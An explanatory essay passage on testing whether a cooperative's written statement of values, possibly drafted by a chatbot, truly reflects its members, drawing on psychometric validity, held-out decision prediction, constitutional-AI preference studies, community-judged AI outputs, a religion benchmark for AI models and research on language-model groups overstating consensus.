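> We all want to keep the founders' supper, but we disagree about subletting. Fifty of us would allow it if the member makes no profit, 30 would forbid it, and 10 would allow it at any rent.

An applicant would learn from this what the members share and what they still disagree about. In a building of 90 people, though, neighbours may well guess who the ten are, so the secretary should ask the ten before publishing the number.

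## Tests that do not rest on approval

A statement can include every bloc in the cooperative and still be a poor guide to how the members will settle their next dispute. To check how well it predicts this, the board needs a test other than the members' reaction to the text.

Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests, because nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety and compare a test score with it. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking a test against a network of predictions. If a test measures anxiety, people with high scores should, for example, sleep worse before an exam, and their scores should fall after successful treatment. A failed prediction is a reason to doubt the test or the theory behind it.

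Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that a measure should agree with other measures of the same trait and differ from measures of other traits. An anxiety questionnaire that mostly measures how much people like to complain fails this test, even if its scores are consistent. They also warned that two measures may agree only because they share a method.

By these standards, a statement that puts openness first should fit both the cooperative's lettings record and its members' private rankings, and it should fit the cooperative better than the building next door. A second approval vote would add little evidence, since flattery could inflate both votes.

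### Predicting decisions

The prediction test uses held-out decisions, which are choices the group made that the statement's writer never saw. The cooperative could run it like this:

1. Someone other than the secretary takes the last 20 contested decisions from the minutes and keeps them from the chatbot. Using the last 20 prevents anyone from picking convenient ones.
2. That person describes each decision as a choice between two options that were really open, such as spending a surplus on the courtyard or on a lower service charge, and lists the options in random order.
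3. Outsiders who know nothing about the building predict all 20 decisions. Some have no statement to go on. Others read a neighbouring cooperative's statement, the chatbot's statement, or a text that a long-standing member wrote alone.

Readers without a statement will still predict some decisions correctly, because people in most buildings would make the same choice, such as repairing a leaking roof. The member's text has an unfair advantage because its writer lived through the decisions, but its score gives a rough idea of how predictable those decisions are. The invented scores below, out of 20, show some possible results.

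| No statement | Neighbour's statement | Chatbot's statement | Member's text | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12 | 16 | 17 | The chatbot's statement contains real information about this cooperative |
| 11 | 16 | 16 | 17 | The chatbot's statement describes housing cooperatives in general |
| 11 | 11 | 12 | 17 | The decisions follow a pattern that the chatbot missed |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 | The decisions follow no pattern that anyone has put into words |
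| 11 | 11 | 5 | 17 | The chatbot's statement misleads its readers |

The cooperative's actual paragraph would probably score about 12, because a reader who knows only that members honour the past and stay open to new ideas has no way to choose between the courtyard and the service charge.

Twenty decisions is a small sample. Someone tossing a coin would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time. If a reader gets 16 right, the reader's true success rate on such decisions could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

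Comparisons between texts are uncertain too. Suppose two people predict the same set of decisions, and the one who has read the statement gets 16 right while the one who hasn't gets 11. Only the decisions that one got right and the other got wrong can separate them. If the person with the statement was right on seven of these and the other person on two, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to the statement about 9% of the time. Extra readers would even out individual differences, but halving the uncertainty would take about 80 decisions, which a small cooperative may need years to make. The board should ignore a gap of one or two correct predictions.

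### Reconstructing people's choices

AI researchers already use a version of this test. When people choose between pairs of chatbot answers during training, they usually don't give reasons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to turn such choices into a short list of principles, known as a constitution. A language model suggests principles that could explain the choices. A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group, and the researchers discard principles that do badly when tested on the choices. To score the list, they have a model use it to choose between the same pairs of answers, and count how many of the original choices the model reproduces.

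In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested such lists on held-out choices from three collections, using six model set-ups. On average, a model with a list reproduced 64.5% of people's choices, compared with 50% for guessing, so the lists captured some of what people wanted, but far from all of it.

The result also depended on how the researchers applied a list. When they replaced the model's overall judgment with a majority vote among the principles, the score fell to 60.7%, and the two procedures agreed on only 73% of choices. Models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both classified a principle as applicable, they agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with 81% within a single model. Rewriting weak principles brought the two procedures closer together, but raised the model's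 score by only one point.

A prediction score depends on both the statement and its readers, who may interpret a word such as "fairness" differently. A high score also doesn't prove that a statement gives the members' real reasons. Clifford and colleagues found that lists with quite different content could reconstruct people's choices equally well.

### When people prefer a different list

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) argues that choices alone reveal too little about people's reasons. In one example, a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!", two answers politely ask what this means, and someone prefers the longer one. A model might learn from this choice that people like detail, but the person explained that the shorter answer, which asked the user to rephrase "in English", seemed snarky and dismissive.

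Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, produced a list of ten principles, five drawn from such written reasons and five from people's general statements about how AI should behave. The researchers asked 51 people to compare this list with one of the same length from the inverse method. Forty-one preferred the grounded list for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. Forty-three thought it had the better moral grounding, and two chose the other list.

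Another 50 people rated individual principles without seeing either list, and the advantage disappeared. The inverse method's principles scored slightly higher on every measure, though most of the differences could have been due to chance. People who saw both lists could notice that only one list mentioned false information and bias, which nobody could tell from a single principle.

Preference and prediction can favour different lists because some important values rarely affect which of two answers a person chooses. The grounded list includes "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone". If both answers are true and harmless, that principle can't predict the choice. The inverse method's list was mostly about clear structure and detail, which often differ between two answers from a chatbot that already behaves well. The researchers couldn't use prediction to score the five principles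 drawn from general statements, because those principles didn't come from choices.

The cooperative's prediction test has the same weakness. All 90 members might agree that they would never evict a family in winter. If nobody has ever proposed such an eviction, a sentence stating this agreement would predict none of the 20 decisions, even though it would be true and a family on the waiting list would want to know it.

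Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model trained on the grounded list gave harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model. The principles people preferred did matter, but in situations that ordinary choices rarely cover. The cooperative could allow for this by adding a few invented emergencies to the test and asking members privately, before they read the draft, what the building should do.

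### Groups that fail their own values

Someone could object that the prediction test counts a statement as false whenever the community fails to live up to it. A congregation may sincerely value hospitality and still turn people away because its volunteers are tired or afraid. If outsiders who read its statement predict its decisions badly, the statement may still be correct and the congregation may be hypocritical.

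If a sentence misdescribes how the board fills its flats, members' hypocrisy doesn't excuse the error. A sentence about members' attitudes or commitments needs other predictions, because people can hold a value and fail to act on it. Those people usually behave differently afterwards from people who never held the value. They apologise, make excuses, criticise one another or vote to change the practice.

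The test can include reactions as well as decisions. Suppose outsiders read "we stay open to new people" and correctly predict only four of ten lettings, but nine of ten reactions, such as whether anyone complained when a member's cousin got a flat and whether the board had to justify itself. Someone guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time, so the members probably hold the value but fail to live up to it. If the outsiders had got only five reactions right, the board would have no reason from this record to think that members hold the value at all.

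This defence is easy to abuse, because anyone can blame a failed prediction on human weakness. Whoever runs the test should therefore write down beforehand which reactions would count. Silence is also hard to interpret, because members who never saw the lettings figures could not have complained about them.

### Who is fit to judge

Someone has to decide whether a complaint counts as a reaction or whether a sentence fits the record. Researchers who study people through interviews and observation often ask those people whether the findings are right, a practice known as member checking. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), considered it the most important way to establish that findings are credible.

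Politeness and dislike of criticism can distort member checking, just as they can distort an approval vote, and participants may defer to the researcher as the expert. Janice Morse and colleagues argued in 2002 that findings combine many people's accounts, so participants should not be expected to recognise their own. David Thomas's 2017 review found little evidence that member checking improves research.

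The secretary's message to the 90 members was a member check and had most of these faults. But members can also decide what would count as a mistake, as well as approve or reject a finished text.

For *TALES*, 24 people at an Indian academic institution read AI-written stories set in their own regions, marked whatever seemed wrong, and explained why. One pointed out that a model had described khakhra, a ready-to-eat snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast. The researchers sorted the comments into seven kinds of error, including clichés, oversimplification and events unlikely in that setting. Then 108 people from 71 regions used the list to check 540 stories, and found errors in 88% of them. The first 24 readers were mostly men in their twenties, so older people or women might have added other kinds of error.

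The researchers also turned the errors into quiz questions. On average, the models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages, so they could often answer questions about facts they had gotten wrong in a story. A chatbot could therefore answer every question about the cooperative's rules correctly and still misrepresent them in a paragraph.

In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 members of five African communities to judge 199 illustrated AI stories about everyday life with diabetes. Members scored each story from 0 to 100 and marked the words and parts of images that influenced them. They later met to discuss stories they had disagreed on, and could keep or change their judgments.

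Many of the participants' objections would not have come up in a simple fact check. A Kikuyu name in an otherwise generic story seemed "thrown in". An AmaXhosa participant complained of "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

Hausa members agreed with one another more than Xichangana members did, reaching 0.81 and 0.33 respectively on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among Xichangana members was lower partly because they gave nearly every story a low score and differed on the finer distinctions. A group therefore needs several judges and should publish how closely they agreed.

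AI judges could not reliably replace community members. Five models' scores correlated closely with those of Luo members (0.82 to 0.89), but none reliably tracked those of AmaXhosa members. The models also rated the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than members did. Nobody could have known in which communities to trust the models without the members' own scores.

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, also had community members define the criteria. They worked with blind and partially sighted people in Britain and residents of two Indian states, and treated each participant as an expert on their own experience rather than a representative of everyone like them. The study also separated choosing the criteria from scoring. In the cooperative, a dozen members from different staircases could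 list what any description must get right, and two others could check the draft against the list.

### The AllFaith Benchmark

Institutions also judge how AI describes their own communities. In May 2026, four American universities released the AllFaith Benchmark, which tests how models handle religion. Deseret News (2026) lists them as Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). The idea came from the Latter-day Saint church, according to the host of an interview published by Sinai and Synapses.

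One test measures how often models bring up religion unprompted. For *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, researchers collected 343 questions on subjects such as forgiveness and grief, many of them from real chats. They asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, then checked whether models' answers did. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that people considered religion relevant to questions about grief and loss 59% of the time, while models mentioned it 16% of the time. On ethical questions, such as whether to lie to a friend, the figures were 45% and 5%.

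The design produced part of this gap, because the researchers kept only the 150 questions on which people's expectations and models' answers differed most. They also asked people to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone who would expect a friend to mention prayer may not want a chatbot to. A model that answered "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years and didn't mention religion scored zero. A single reference to a pastor earned full credit, so a model could score perfectly even if it misdescribed every religion it mentioned.

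The other main test, the conversion experiment in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, covered 20 models and all 182 possible moves between 14 religious or non-religious outlooks. On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The paper does not call this bias, but Baylor did in its announcement, *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), as did David Wingate, the consortium's academic lead, in the interview with Sinai and Synapses.

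In the same announcement, the Baylor ethicist Paul Martens said the benchmarks should test whether models "fairly and accurately reflect our lived traditions". Scholars at a religious university are well placed to judge whether a model has stated their tradition's teaching correctly, but they have less authority on how people live it. The Catholic Church forbids contraception, but in Pew surveys more than four in five American Catholics have said the church should allow it. A model that described Catholics as opposed to contraception would misdescribe most American members, even though it had the doctrine right.

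The survey doesn't fill this gap, because it sampled American adults in general. About 22% were Catholic, and 18% described their religion as "nothing in particular". Their answers show what the public expects to hear, but not whether Baptists or Jews would recognise a model's account of their faith. Participants who were more religious expected more references to religion, so a survey of committed members might have found an even larger difference. The universities could ask members of each tradition to judge the same answers as the scholars, and publish both sets of judgments.

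The cooperative's board is in a similar position to the universities. It knows the rules better than most members, so it can check a sentence about the rules, but it would have to ask the nurses on night shifts what they think of them.

### Models as stand-in members

There is direct evidence against relying on a chatbot to play the 90 members and judge the draft, even if the board is short of time. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, each simulated participant started from a real person's first answer to a logic puzzle. Of the 45 human groups where everyone had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. Simulated versions of the same groups reached full agreement 85% of the time in an ordinary chat mode and 96% in a mode with longer reasoning.

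The simulated groups' agreement was also a poor sign of accuracy. When the researchers replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words, 74% of the groups in the reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. In a much smaller study on the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no right answer, the simulated participants held on to their opinions more stubbornly than people did. So the cooperative can't correct for the problem by assuming simulated members always agree too much.

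A model may contain accurate information about a group without using it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared how American groups differ in Pew surveys with how a small language model represents the same groups internally. Each group shared two traits, such as being a Democrat and under 30. In some parts of the model, the two patterns matched fairly well, with correlations of up to 0.63.

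When Robbani replaced the whole identity in a model's prompt with another, the model's predicted answers moved by less than 2% of their average error. If a prediction was off by ten points, changing the identity would shift it by less than a fifth of a point. Robbani studied mainly one small model, and larger ones may use more of the information they contain. But the result shows why a chatbot's detailed account of dockworkers is weak evidence that it can vote as they would.

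The secretary can check whether simulated members answer like the real ones before relying on them. The chatbot would answer ten questions twice, first as the building's nurses and teachers and then as a building full of bankers. The real members would already have answered the same questions privately. If the chatbot's answers hardly change between the two rounds, it is not using the description. If they change but the first set doesn't match the real members' answers, it may be relying on a stereotype. Even a close match would justify using simulated answers only for similar questions, and only to decide what to ask the members next.
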